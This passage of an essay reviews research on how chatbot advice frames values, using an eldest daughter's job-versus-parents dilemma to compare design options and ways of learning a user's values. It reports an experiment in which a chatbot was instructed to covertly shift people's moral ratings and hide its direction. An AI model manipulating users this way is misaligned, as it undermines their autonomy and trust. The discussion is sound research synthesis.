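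One experiment isolates the effect of framing, though in a political decision. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) assigned American adults to one of three chatbots that gave the same accurate facts about defence spending. One was neutral, and the other two framed the facts in values that favoured either a cut or an increase. Among the 336 people who finished, spending preferences moved in the direction of the frame. However, about a third of conservatives hardened their position against the chatbot that favoured cuts, and over half of liberals did so against the one that favoured increases. Another 178 people dropped out or failed to complete the task, which could have made the groups less comparable. The experiment measured preferences about a budget, so it shows that framing can change a choice but not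 whether it changes the values behind that choice.

### Evidence from India and Hong Kong

All of Rahman's and Wise's participants lived in the United States, so the results may not apply elsewhere. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested Gemini's influence on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India. In 22 of 24 comparisons, outcomes in India differed significantly from those in one of the other two countries.

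The closest study of how a model's default lean affects non-Western users is about writing. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to email their boss asking for two weeks' leave. Some participants, chosen at random, received autocomplete suggestions from GPT-4o. Nobody had instructed the model to be Western, but its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for the food and Christmas for the festival.

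The AI suggestions made Indian and American texts more alike. Their average similarity rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. A statistical model trained to identify the writer's country was right for 90.6% of the texts written without AI and 83.5% of those written with it. For the emails alone, which don't mention dishes or festivals that could reveal the country, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

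Suggestions moved Indian writing toward unassisted American writing (d = 0.22) more than they moved American writing toward unassisted Indian writing (d = 0.12). Both effects are small, and Agarwal and colleagues compared them without testing the difference. In their examples, Indians writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while those with suggestions tended to write about family gatherings, gifts and warmth.

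None of this shows that the writers' values changed. On average, the model wrote about half the text in the Indians' assisted work, which explains some of the similarity. Participants completed a values survey only once, at the end, so it could not measure change. The researchers used it to confirm that the two countries differed. Choices of subject barely changed, with 3 of 24 Indians writing about Christmas without AI and 5 of 36 with it.

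In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) measured people's moral judgments and followed them for two weeks. They recruited 54 people through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one whose data were incomplete. The other 53 talked in Chinese to a chatbot running on ByteDance's Doubao model. They rated how immoral eight acts were, from 1 to 9, including a manager promoting an incompetent relative and a father requiring his son to become a pilot like him. After each rating, they chatted with the chatbot for five minutes. In four of the chats, it secretly tried to lower a rating above 5 or raise one below 5. In the other four, it discussed something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.

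Initially lenient ratings became stricter, rising on average from 3.2 to 4.4 after the chat and 4.7 two weeks later. Initially strict ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then 6.8. Average ratings hardly changed after the unrelated chats.

The evidence is stronger for an immediate effect than for a lasting one. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, which is also where extreme ratings tend to drift when people answer a second time. Teng and colleagues checked for this by comparing the persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of the midpoint, and still found an immediate shift. Over the following two weeks, high control ratings also fell while the persuaded ones stayed where they were, so the gap between them narrowed. The researchers interpret this as persistence, but they did not report how the change from the first rating to the last compared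 with that of matched controls, which would settle the question.

The experiment also differs from a default framing because the chatbot was instructed to persuade and to hide which way it was pushing. It shows what a chatbot can do to moral judgments when someone intends that effect. A judgment about one manager is also narrower than a value. A participant could judge him less harshly after hearing about the pressure he was under and still care about fairness as much as before.

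### When influence becomes imposition

Any adviser has to choose which considerations to mention. A sister who hears about the job offer will probably mention their mother's health before the firm's pension scheme. Neither she nor a chatbot could list everything relevant and give each item the correct weight. Even a plain list has an order, and an answer that left out both the parents and the career would be useless. People also often seek advice because they hope to see a matter differently. Influencing someone is therefore not wrong in itself, and a half-point rise in self-enhancement doesn't show that anyone mistreated Rahman's participants.

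Akbulut and colleagues distinguish rational persuasion, which offers facts and reasons that a person can examine and reject, from manipulation, which deliberately bypasses the person's reasoning. On their account, manipulation wrongs people even if it fails to change their minds. A default framing doesn't usually fit this definition, since nobody may have intended it, but it can still impose values on someone. The sister's advice is acceptable partly because the daughter knows her sister's views and can allow for them, ask an aunt who disagrees, and later decide that her sister was wrong. These protections weaken, and influence comes closer to imposition, when the user can't notice the framing, has no real alternative, or would not endorse the change if she understood it.

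Users notice some frames and miss others. In Wise's experiment, many people resisted a frame that clashed with their politics. Shahid and colleagues showed a new group of readers the human comments beside GPT-4's rewrites, and those who opposed same-sex marriage or Islam found the human versions closer to their own values. The people in these studies had firm views or a second version to compare. A user with neither may miss the framing, particularly when the chatbot doesn't recommend anything. Teng and colleagues infer that their participants were unaware of the persuasion because they found both kinds of chatbot equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since a person can like a chatbot and still notice the persuasion.

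Switching to another chatbot may not offer much of an alternative. Rahman's three chatbots, from three companies, all moved people in nearly the same direction. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared essays by people and by language models on 195 debates from the *New York Times*. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human writers' main arguments were unique, compared with 3.4% of the models'. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that models' value profiles cluster more tightly than those of any human population, although smaller open models vary more. The daughter can still ask her aunt, or tell the chatbot that her family comes first, but she has less reason to do either if the first answer seemed neutral.

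Agarwal and colleagues call the effect of their writing suggestions cultural imperialism. Their participants had more freedom than that term implies, because they could see each suggestion and dismiss it by typing on, and they accepted only about one in eight. The term better fits the gradual loss of detail in their writing, which is harder to notice than an unwanted mention of pizza. It also fits autocomplete better than chatbots, since writers usually can't tell autocomplete what to change.

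Endorsement is the hardest condition to test, because a person's approval may itself result from the influence. If the conversation has made the daughter care more about success, she will naturally approve of advice that favours it. If the shift fades within minutes, a researcher could wait until her priorities have returned to where they were, show her how they had moved, and ask whether she stands by what she decided in between. Rahman and colleagues told participants the purpose of the study at the end but do not report asking this.

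## Deciding whose values the system should follow

A developer who declines to choose a framing for advice leaves the model's default in place. Developers have four main options: apply one common standard to everyone, follow the prevailing values of the user's community, follow the individual's own values, or show several value frames side by side with labels. The eldest daughter would get a different answer about the job abroad under each option.

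### Four answers to the same question

The case for a common standard rests on equal treatment. Two people who bring the same problem to the same product should get the same help, whatever their relatives believe. Outsiders can also check one published standard more easily than millions of private ones. The most defensible versions are limited in scope. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, calls alignment "minimalist" if it ties a system to some plausible scheme of human values and avoids unsafe outcomes, without seeking the best scheme for everyone. He also describes a "maximalist" alternative. *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) criticizes research on pluralism for often treating minimalist constraints as secondary to representing people's views.

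Under a thin standard, the chatbot would give the daughter accurate information about the cost of care and questions to ask the firm. It would check that her parents would be safe without her and that nobody was threatening her, then leave the decision to her. That may be less help than she wanted. A thicker standard could add principles, such as that birth order shouldn't decide who gives up a career, but many families would reject it.

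IFIT, an organisation that works on conflict and polarisation, proposes the community option in *Values in Conflict* (2026). It wants chatbots to follow the predominant values of the user's place and culture by default, so that advice fits what the people around the user expect. This fit has practical value for the daughter, who will have to live with her relatives' reactions. Gabriel adds that shared values help communities solve collective problems and keep relationships stable. Defaults matter most to people who never change their settings, and local values might suit more of them than the individualist lean that audits have measured.

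This answer would begin with her parents and treat the offer as a family matter. It might suggest which relatives to consult first, how much money a child living away would normally send home, and how to ask the firm for a later start. It would probably advise her to stay, or to go only with her parents' blessing.

Supporters of following the individual's values can reply that the decision is the daughter's and that neither a company nor a national majority knows her. *Personalisation within bounds* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists greater control over the technology among the benefits of personalisation, along with better representation of people whose values developers overlook. If the daughter has said that her parents' care matters most to her and achievement comes second, the chatbot would weigh them in that order. It might even recommend the job, because two years of the higher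 salary would pay for a nurse. Her neighbour, who has the opposite priorities, would get different advice.

The side-by-side option needs no information about the user. The daughter would see a few short passages with headings such as "If your parents' care comes first", "If building your own life comes first" and "If fairness between brothers and sisters comes first". Each would give a recommendation and its likely downsides. She could then take each passage's framing into account, much as she does with her sister's known opinions.

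### Why a survey average can't settle the advice

A survey average describes what people in a place believe, but it doesn't establish that they are right or that any one of them should act on the majority's view. Gabriel explains this through the philosophical distinction between facts and values. Nobody can work out what people ought to do just by studying what they do or believe, because they could be mistaken. So even a perfect measurement of the gap between a chatbot's advice and national opinion wouldn't show that the advice was bad. Suppose 70% of people in the daughter's country think an eldest child should stay. They answered a general question, without knowing that her parents are healthy or that her brother lives next door.

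An average can also hide who holds which view. In an example adapted from Wu and Bodhwani, a country has equal numbers of older and younger people, and 80% of the older group and 20% of the younger group say the eldest should stay. The national figure is (80% + 20%) ÷ 2 = 50%. A model that predicted 20% for the older group and 80% for the younger group would still match it. The older group also includes most of the people who would receive the care.

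*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that inequality shapes the distribution of opinion, so a system that copies that distribution may repeat old exclusions. Where most people agree with the World Values Survey item that men make better business executives, a chatbot that followed the majority would have a reason to advise the daughter to leave the career to her brother. She may have turned to a chatbot because everyone around her thinks this. Similarly, a chatbot that followed a national default would treat the customs of a family from a religious minority as exceptions.

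Demographic groups are a fairly weak guide to individuals' values. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, inferred value profiles from people's judgments and grouped people by profile. These groups predicted judgments far better than demographic groups of the same size. Some advantage is unsurprising, since the profiles came from judgments, but the result is still a reason not to infer someone's values from their demographic group.

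Defenders of the community option can fairly reply that every default imposes values on someone, and that a daughter in Lagos gains little if the assumptions of raters in another country replace her neighbours' majority view. IFIT proposes community values only as a starting point, which she could override. But she can override a default only if she knows it exists, and doing so requires dissenters to state their disagreement, perhaps on a phone that their relatives can read.

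The chatbot can keep the most useful part of the community option by treating local expectations as facts about the user's situation. It can help the daughter plan by telling her, "Your relatives may expect you to stay, and some may blame you if you go," without adding, "You should stay, because most people here would."

### When the user's own values are the problem

Suppose the daughter's brother uses the same product. He believes that daughters should look after parents and sons shouldn't have to, and he asks how to get his sister to turn the job down. A chatbot that followed each user's values would help him pressure her and help her resist. Kirk and colleagues list the reinforcement of existing biases as a risk to individuals and polarisation as a risk to society. This family would have both on a small scale, because the chatbot would give each sibling arguments for what they already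 thought.

A chatbot can follow a user's values without helping the user override someone else. Gabriel cites John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they would harm another person. With that limit, the chatbot could help the brother explain his view and work out what care he could offer, but it wouldn't help him exaggerate their mother's illness. Fragmentation is harder to prevent, because it could build up from many individually harmless answers. It is also mostly a prediction. Kirk and colleagues drew heavily on research into social media and recommender systems, because companies had not yet released personalised chatbots on a large scale.

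People can also form their values under pressure. Gabriel quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that a person with few opportunities and little hope "may be more easily reconciled to deprivations" than someone more fortunate. A daughter who has heard since childhood that her ambitions are selfish may say she doesn't mind staying. A system that recorded this as her settled priority would help keep her there.

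One remedy is to follow informed preferences, meaning what the person would want if she were rational and had the relevant facts. For example, would the daughter still want to stay if she knew that her brother would share the care, or that the firm would hold the post for a year? This approach corrects factual mistakes, but as Gabriel points out, it can't rule out harmful aims, because a well-informed person can still want to hurt herself or others.

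A chatbot could also use the idea of informed preferences to justify overruling people. It is easy to claim that a woman who puts her parents first would think differently if she were freer, and a chatbot with individualist values might do so often. It is safer to give her the facts and ask what she wants than to answer for an imagined, better-informed version of her. If she has considered the alternatives and still puts her parents first, the chatbot has no good reason to treat her sense of duty as a sign that she isn't free.

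### Who writes a common standard

Few people have helped set the standards that chatbots already follow. Kirk and colleagues cite one early project in which about 20 workers supplied 80% of the human feedback, and another in which five contractors supplied half. These figures are several years old. Written principles can have a similar problem. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles, which found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were under-represented.

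The documents also agreed less than their shared terms made it seem, because they differed on what the principles meant and how to apply them. Similarly, everyone in the daughter's family could endorse fairness and still disagree about whether it is fair to expect more of the eldest.

OpenAI acknowledges part of this difficulty in *Our approach to the Model Spec*. The company writes that if it trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Even if it avoids doing so, the default framing of a model's answers still contains smaller moral judgments.

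A standard can be good even if it comes from a biased source. A rule against helping anyone confine the daughter would be sound whoever wrote it. The other options need common rules too, since "follow the user's values" is also a rule that one company applies to everybody. Companies can also improve how they choose principles. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) favours principles that come from a fair process of social deliberation and that people actively endorse, with some variation for local customs.

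Such a process may never be completely fair. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) cites an argument by Henselmans and colleagues that no single system can be fairly aligned with many stakeholders at once, and describes recent pluralistic research as letting stakeholders set their own targets instead. If the argument is right, it probably counts more against a standard that ranks family and career for everyone than against a ban on helping people coerce each other, which leaves stakeholders more room to set different targets.

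### The cost of showing several frames

Three sets of advice are more work to read than one, and the daughter still has to choose between them. This is hardest for people who are upset or short of time, as many people who ask for advice are.

The developer also has to select the frames. A choice between "family" and "personal growth" leaves out religious duty and fairness between siblings, and the order of the options may favour the first. Sorensen's definition of Overton pluralism calls for all reasonable answers, so somebody must decide which answers are reasonable. Developers have little evidence to guide them. None of the studies that met the strictest criteria in Wu and Bodhwani's survey tested whether a model covered the range of views within a particular country or subgroup, so a developer can't easily look up which frames people in the daughter's town would recognise.

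*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns that without suitable interface design, a product may reduce a model's diverse output to a single voice. A summary that ends with "on balance, though, you deserve this chance" would have this effect.

Supporters of this option can reply that every option involves selection, and that here the user can see it and object. The answer can also be short, with two or three frames of a couple of sentences each and a question about which is closest to the user's own view. Headings should name values rather than nationalities, because a heading such as "the Indian view" would assign one position to more than a billion people, many of whom reject it.

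IFIT has drafted a rubric that could help reviewers detect a tilt. For even treatment of opposing values, a model scores:

- 0 if it treats one side as irrational, backward or immoral
- 1 if it acknowledges both sides but presents one as more reasonable or mature
- 2 if it presents both as understandable and coherent
- 3 if it argues well for each and presents both as real options.

Under one part of the rubric, an answer that contrasts the daughter's "growth" with her "guilt" would score at most 1. Another part gives full marks to a model that can explain how its answer would change under different default values. IFIT describes the rubric as incomplete and reports no tests of it.

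It isn't yet clear whether people can use side-by-side answers well. Wu and Bodhwani want researchers to test whether users can discover alternative views, steer a system predictably and correct its mistaken assumptions about them, which can't be determined by counting the viewpoints in a model's output. They cite *A Roadmap to Impactful Pluralistic Alignment Research* (Poole-Dayan and colleagues, 2026) in support of such studies.

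### Respecting disagreement without relativism

Designers can adapt advice to people's values without accepting moral relativism, the view that acts are right or wrong only relative to the standards of a society or a person. A relativist chatbot would have no basis for objecting if the daughter's relatives took her passport and local standards allowed it. Relativism doesn't support tolerance either. In *Morality* (1972), the philosopher Bernard Williams criticised people who say that "right" can only mean "right for a given society" and then conclude that societies shouldn't interfere with each other. That conclusion is a moral claim about all societies, which their own premise rules out.

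Designers can respect reasonable disagreement even if the daughter's question has a correct answer. Gabriel draws on the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that people hold different but reasonable beliefs about how to live. Even a designer who had found the true moral theory couldn't persuade all of them by evidence and argument alone. Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on people who don't accept it, and could lead to domination. Gabriel concludes that designers should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can each endorse, possibly for different reasons. He examines three ways to find them.

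One approach is to build on human rights, which have defenders in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. Rights against violence and confinement would protect the daughter from her relatives, but they give little guidance on whether she should take the job. Rights to goods such as health care would bring her parents' needs into the decision, but these rights have less global support. Human rights also apply mainly between individuals and states, so they don't establish what a daughter owes her parents.

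Another approach is Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Gabriel expects that people in this position would want AI to be safe and, more tentatively, that they would want opportunities for human control. In the family's case, someone who didn't know whether they were the daughter, her mother or her brother would probably reject a chatbot that quietly took one side.

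The third is social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual views into a collective decision. Gabriel sees serious obstacles, because people's preferences are often inconsistent and mathematical results, starting with those of Condorcet and Kenneth Arrow, show that every method of combining them has limits.

The weak point here is the word "reasonable". It is unclear whether it covers the belief that an eldest daughter must stay when an eldest son could go. The political theories Gabriel draws on assume that people are free and equal, which counts against giving her less say because she is a woman. A family that rejects this premise will see it as another imposed value. Gabriel accepts that some constraints should hold even against practices with wide local support. That is a moral commitment, not a neutral finding, and a company that relies on it should tell its users so.

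Gabriel was writing about principles for AI in general. The task is somewhat easier for a chatbot that adapts, because its users only have to agree on the rules for adapting the advice, not on what the daughter owes her parents.

### Limits on personalisation

Kirk and colleagues proposed three tiers of such rules. National or international authorities set restrictions that nobody can change, the provider may add its own restrictions and requirements, and the user decides the rest. In the daughter's case, the law might forbid the chatbot to help with threats, the provider might require it to admit uncertainty, and she could ask it to put family first.

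The difficulty with this framework is its top tier, which makes a government's restrictions the hardest to change. A government can write majority values into law, including laws that restrict what women may do. Gabriel rejects the idea that governing a territory gives someone the right to decide how people there use AI. The top tier therefore needs a standard that also applies to governments, and human rights are the most obvious candidate.

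The tiers are meant to limit the harms of personalisation while keeping its benefits. Kirk and colleagues list eight benefits and eleven risks, often in pairs. For example, adapting to a user's values may make answers more useful, but that usefulness may encourage over-reliance. *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2024), a later article in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, also makes the case against leaving these choices to developers, because a few developers or researchers typically dictate the norms for hundreds of millions of users, which risks excluding some groups.

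In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person a chatbot that remembered earlier sessions, one that had a summary of the person's survey answers, or one with no personal information. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the chatbot and how useful they found it more than personalisation did. Personalisation did affect their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. Limiting personalisation alone may therefore do little about attachment. The experiment compared sources of personal information, not value frames, so it did not test the risk of confirming prejudice.

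### OpenAI's line between tone and substance

OpenAI set out its limits on localisation, meaning adaptation to a country, in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026). Its OpenAI for Countries programme offers governments local versions of its models, since few countries can build a leading model. The company was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching approaches, and was exploring pilots with other countries.

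In every deployment, OpenAI prohibits using its models to enable severe harms such as persecution or mass surveillance, to manipulate people, or to undermine human autonomy. In the company's own consumer products, localisation may affect language or tone but "cannot change the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires an omission, the chatbot must tell the user what type of information is missing and why. It must also identify any added information.

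These commitments are based on OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI reorganised it around five values in October 2026, as explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, so the February policy refers to an earlier version.

Separating tone from substance works well for factual questions. Students in Tallinn and Texas should read the same death toll for the same war. Advice is harder, because choosing what to mention is most of its substance. Suppose the new job would double the daughter's salary and her mother fell twice last winter. One answer might give four sentences to the salary and half a sentence to the falls, and another might do the reverse. Both would be accurate and could be equally warm. Tone isn't always neutral either, since a gentle phrase like "You're allowed to want this" also favours going.

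"Balance" in OpenAI's wording can be read in two ways. If it includes the weight an answer gives to each consideration, localisation can't change that weight, and users everywhere get the default along with any individualist lean. That is hard to reconcile with the policy's stated aim of reflecting "cultural norms and values". If it covers only the reporting of facts, localisation can change most of what matters in advice without breaking the rule. The explicit promise about omissions covers only those the law requires, so it doesn't clearly apply to an answer that leaves out the mother's falls because of the values it applies. The Estonian pilot is unlikely to show which reading is right, because it concerns schoolwork.

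A more workable rule for advice would separate the facts from the weight given to them. An answer should include every known fact that could change the decision, whether the person puts family or career first. For the daughter, that means the salary, the falls, the cost of a carer and whether the firm would wait. The order and emphasis could follow her own values, provided she has stated them and the system tells her which values it used. Deciding which facts could matter still takes judgment, but a reviewer could compare a family-first answer with a career-first one and check whether either omits a fact that the other includes.

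A system can combine the four options. It can protect everyone with a minimal common standard, use the user's stated values to weigh considerations, and offer a few frames when it doesn't know the user's values. It can treat community values as information about how the community is likely to react, unless the user asks to follow them. In the table, a request includes a plain statement of priorities, such as "my family comes first".

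| Rule | Part of the advice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| May vary | Language, formality, and examples that fit the user's stated location | These help the user follow the advice and usually favour neither option, though reviewers should check the tone for a tilt |
| May vary | Local laws, prices and the likely reactions of other people | These are facts about the user's situation, and mentioning them doesn't endorse them |
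| Only on request | The order and weight of the considerations | These largely determine the advice |
| Only on request | The values of a country, religion or community as the standard for the advice | Living in a place doesn't show that the user shares its majority's values |
| Only on request | One frame instead of several where values conflict | The user may not want a comparison, but the system shouldn't decide that for her |
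| Fixed | Known facts that could change the decision under any of the competing frames | The user needs them whatever her priorities are |
| Fixed | Refusal to help with coercion, deception or serious harm | The user's values don't give her, or her brother, authority over someone else |
| Fixed | A plain statement of the frame and a way to change it | The user can't correct a framing she doesn't know about |

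## Learning a user's values by asking and from conversation

A chatbot must learn a user's values before it can weigh a decision by them. The eldest daughter could fill in a questionnaire or say in her own words what matters to her. The chatbot could also infer her values from answers she has chosen or rated, or from months of old conversations. All of these methods draw on something she has said or done, unlike a guess from her name or dialect.

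Many users say they would welcome more adaptation to their culture. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, recruited more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore for the Re3Culture dataset. Over 80% of those surveyed called cultural value alignment at least "somewhat necessary". That figure probably overstates demand, because the scale had one negative option and three positive ones, and the respondents had signed up for a study of culture and chatbots.

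Some respondents avoided asking chatbots value-laden questions because the chatbots lacked personal context, which a national profile wouldn't supply. A national profile would also miss differences within a country. Demographic groups in the same country differed by an average of 0.306 points on Schwartz's values, not far below the 0.354 between countries. When Yao and colleagues had language models play members of each culture, the simulated people varied less than real ones. In nearly every culture, the simulated people's values were also closer to what participants thought their community valued than to participants' own values.

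### What a questionnaire predicts

Re3Culture tests whether a general value profile predicts someone's priorities in a particular situation. Participants filled in a 21-item version of Schwartz's questionnaire. They also chose realistic questions that they considered important and distinctive in their culture, ranked the values that should guide the answer, and wrote the answer. GPT-5.4 matched each chosen value to one of Schwartz's ten original values. Yao and colleagues then took pairs of values that a participant had ranked unequally and checked whether the participant's questionnaire scores put them in the same order.

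Suppose the daughter's questionnaire puts self-direction above benevolence, but for the job offer she ranks her parents' care first. That pair counts as a miss. The questionnaires predicted the order correctly for about 53% of pairs, compared with 50% for random ordering. Profiles from people with very different scores did worse, so a person's own questionnaire carries some information about their decisions, but very little.

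The true link between questionnaire scores and chosen values may be stronger than 53% suggests, because two sources of noise pull the result towards 50%. The short questionnaire has only about two items per value, and the matching forced each chosen value into a single category. But a chatbot that derived advice from questionnaire scores would have to make a similar translation, with similar noise.

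Participants' priorities also changed with the topic. In questions about law, rights and social justice, they gave a larger share of their emphasis to conformity than to self-direction (0.201 against 0.153). In questions about personal life choices, they gave much more to self-direction than to conformity (0.361 against 0.115). The job offer is both a personal life choice and a family matter, so a system could make different predictions depending on how it classified her question.

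Questionnaires also have more ordinary problems. One participant in the study by Yun and colleagues had misread items about leadership. Another thought Koreans like her tend to pick the middle of a scale. A third hesitated over whether she wanted her country to be "secure and stable" because she worried it sounded Republican. People may also describe the person they would like to be, even when the instructions ask them not to.

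### Asking about the decision itself

A user can instead say what matters to her in this decision. Re3Culture offers some evidence that such statements are informative. A language model rated participants' written answers as consistent with the values they had ranked for the same question in 95.3% of cases. When the researchers swapped the top two values without changing the answers, consistency fell to 84.5%. The order of the values was therefore informative too, although the model could clearly confirm the original order in only 34.9% of cases.

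This result is weaker than a 95% success rate at predicting decisions, because the same person ranked the values and wrote the answer in one task, so some agreement was almost guaranteed. Still, it suggests that a chatbot can use a stated priority when it writes advice.

The wording of a question can affect whose values the user describes. Re3Culture's participants answered once for themselves and once for what their community expects, and their answers differed. If a chatbot asks the daughter "What is important in your family?", she may well describe her parents' priorities, and the system could record them as hers.

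The system also has to interpret what the user says. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) asked 1,079 Americans to rate, from 0 to 6, how strongly posts from the social network X expressed each of Schwartz's 19 values. After training in what the values mean, each person rated 30 posts, and together they covered 5,211. Everyone who rated the post "Not all disabilities are visible!" saw concern for equality in it, and nobody saw tradition, but they disagreed about humility.

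Epstein and colleagues found low agreement between people about the values expressed in a post. The average rank correlation between two people was 0.201, where 1 means that they put the 19 values in the same order and 0 means that their orders are unrelated. This measure understates agreement on posts that express few values. If two people each see only one value in a post, and not the same one, they agree about the other 17 but their correlation is slightly negative. The comparisons between methods are therefore more informative than the absolute figures.

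| Compared with one person's labels | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without extra training | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o trained on 600 posts that people largely agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

For the individual adjustment, each user answered 25 calibration questions about how far a certain post reflected a certain value. Epstein and colleagues used a pilot with 51 people to choose the posts and values that best captured how raters differed. A statistical model then combined a user's 25 answers with the trained model's labels. Most of the improvement over plain GPT-4o came from learning the consensus (0.129), and calibration added another 0.040. GPT-4o is an old model, so newer ones may need less training, but readers would still disagree with each other.

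People disagreed most about humility, caring and dependability, and the last two are central to the daughter's dilemma. For eight of the 19 values, how strongly people held a value themselves helped predict whether they saw it in a post, which suggests that they partly projected their own values. A model might label "I should be there for Mum" as caring when the daughter meant that she dreads a quarrel.

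Calibration of this kind predicts which values a user sees in other people's writing, not which ones she holds. It could still help a chatbot interpret her words. An easier precaution is to keep her exact words and check their meaning with her before turning them into a score.

### Past choices and ratings

Many chatbots let users choose between two answers or mark an answer as good. These choices take little effort, but they reflect everything that makes an answer better, not only the user's values. Yao and colleagues examined this with PRISM, an existing dataset in which people rated chatbot answers and explained their preferences. They selected 200 users who had talked about values or controversial subjects and used GPT-5.4 to classify the reasons given in 775 conversations.

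Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness, 29.5% factual content and 17.4% fluency. An explanation could give several reasons. The share mentioning values was lowest, at 5.7%, in the quarter of cases where the competing answers expressed the most similar values. It was 15.5% and 13.9% in the middle two quarters, and 10.4% in the quarter where the answers' values were furthest apart.

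People don't always mention a value that influenced them, so 11.4% may be too low. Still, if the daughter prefers an answer that recommends the job, she may simply like that it included the price of a nurse. Some participants in Re3Culture also made the same choice for different reasons. Two from Singapore said that neighbours shouldn't press people to limit their air conditioning in a heatwave, but one put educating people with facts first and the other put freedom to choose first.

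A larger set of ratings can reveal a pattern that one choice can't. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, had one language model read some of a person's past ratings and describe the values that might explain them. A second model, trained for the task, predicted the person's other ratings from this description alone. The researchers compared its errors with those of models given the original ratings, demographic details, or no information about the person.

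They measured information by how much it reduced the prediction error, technically the average log loss:

share of information kept = (error with no information − error with the profile) ÷ (error with no information − error with the original ratings)

Suppose the error is 1.00 with no information, 0.80 with the original ratings and 0.86 with the profile. The ratings reduce the error by 0.20 and the profile reduces it by 0.14, so the profile keeps 70% of the information in the ratings. The best profiles kept more than 70% in each of the four large datasets, which covered political opinions, hate speech, toxic language and moral judgments. Demographic details, which included political party, carried more information than the profiles only for political opinions.

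The profiles kept most of what could be learned from the ratings, but that may not have been much, so the 70% figure doesn't measure their accuracy. In the moral judgments dataset, each "rater" was a value, right or duty instead of a person. Many descriptions recorded tastes, such as tolerance of profanity or a liking for simple answers. These help predict ratings, but they wouldn't help the daughter choose between a job and her parents.

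The main advantage of a profile written in words is that the user can read it. Changing the words also changes the predictions in a sensible way. Another language model, given two profiles and two sets of predictions, matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Sorensen and colleagues warn that the profiles are guesses, that several values can explain the same ratings, and that the model may pick among them arbitrarily. They suggest letting people edit their profile or write it themselves.

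### A month of conversation

Yun and colleagues tested whether a system can learn values from ordinary chat. They recruited 20 people, aged 23 on average, through their own networks. For about a month, participants talked with "Day", a chatbot running on Claude Sonnet 4. The researchers instructed it to chat like a good friend and didn't mention values in the instructions. Participants sent 159 messages on average and spent 3.3 hours chatting, although the study required only 40 minutes. They also completed the 57-item Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ). Then, in a long interview, they judged three things the system had made from their chats.

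The first was a map of the topics they had discussed, with the messages behind each topic. They rated it 3.95 out of 5 for how well it represented their values, and some noticed connections between parts of their lives they hadn't seen before. One objected that if she kept talking about her job, the system's whole picture of her would come from that.

Next, the system answered five questions as if it were the participant. Two were the same for everyone, and participants wrote the other three, such as "What does love mean to you?" Participants rated four unlabelled answers to each question on the same scale as the PVQ, where 6 is most like them. On their own questions, answers based on the chats averaged 4.83, and answers based only on their PVQ scores averaged 4.62. Answers from a character with random values still averaged 3.70, partly because they were pleasant and vague. Each rating also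 covered both content and style, so an answer could score well for sounding like the participant even if it got their values wrong.

Finally, the system filled in the PVQ on each participant's behalf and explained every rating. It matched the participant's own rating exactly 30.1% of the time and came within one point 63.6% of the time. Two random ratings on a six-point scale would be within one point of each other 44% of the time. The system's value scores had a rank correlation of about 0.58 with the participants' own, which Yun and colleagues call moderate.

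These figures overstate how well the system told people apart. For self-direction in thought, 74.6% of its ratings were within one point, but weighted kappa was 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Almost everyone probably rated independent thinking highly, so a high guess was usually close for any participant. Kappa averaged about 0.25 across the 19 values and was highest for humility (0.48) and achievement (0.41). The 0.58 correlation has a similar weakness, since a single average profile would also correlate with everyone's scores if participants mostly shared the same order of values.

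The system also overestimated self-direction and underestimated tradition, a bias that Yun and colleagues think it inherited from its training data. The chats may have contributed too, because only 6.3% of their topics concerned culture. Audits of chatbot advice show a bias in the same direction, so a profile that a developer builds to correct a chatbot's default framing could reintroduce that framing, labelled as the user's own values.

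Participants' complaints show how individual ratings went wrong:

- The system took silence for indifference. It gave one man 2 for national security, which he had rated 5, because the subject had never come up.
- It read too much into details. It cited a cheap kebab lunch as evidence that another man, who had rated being wealthy 5, didn't care about wealth.
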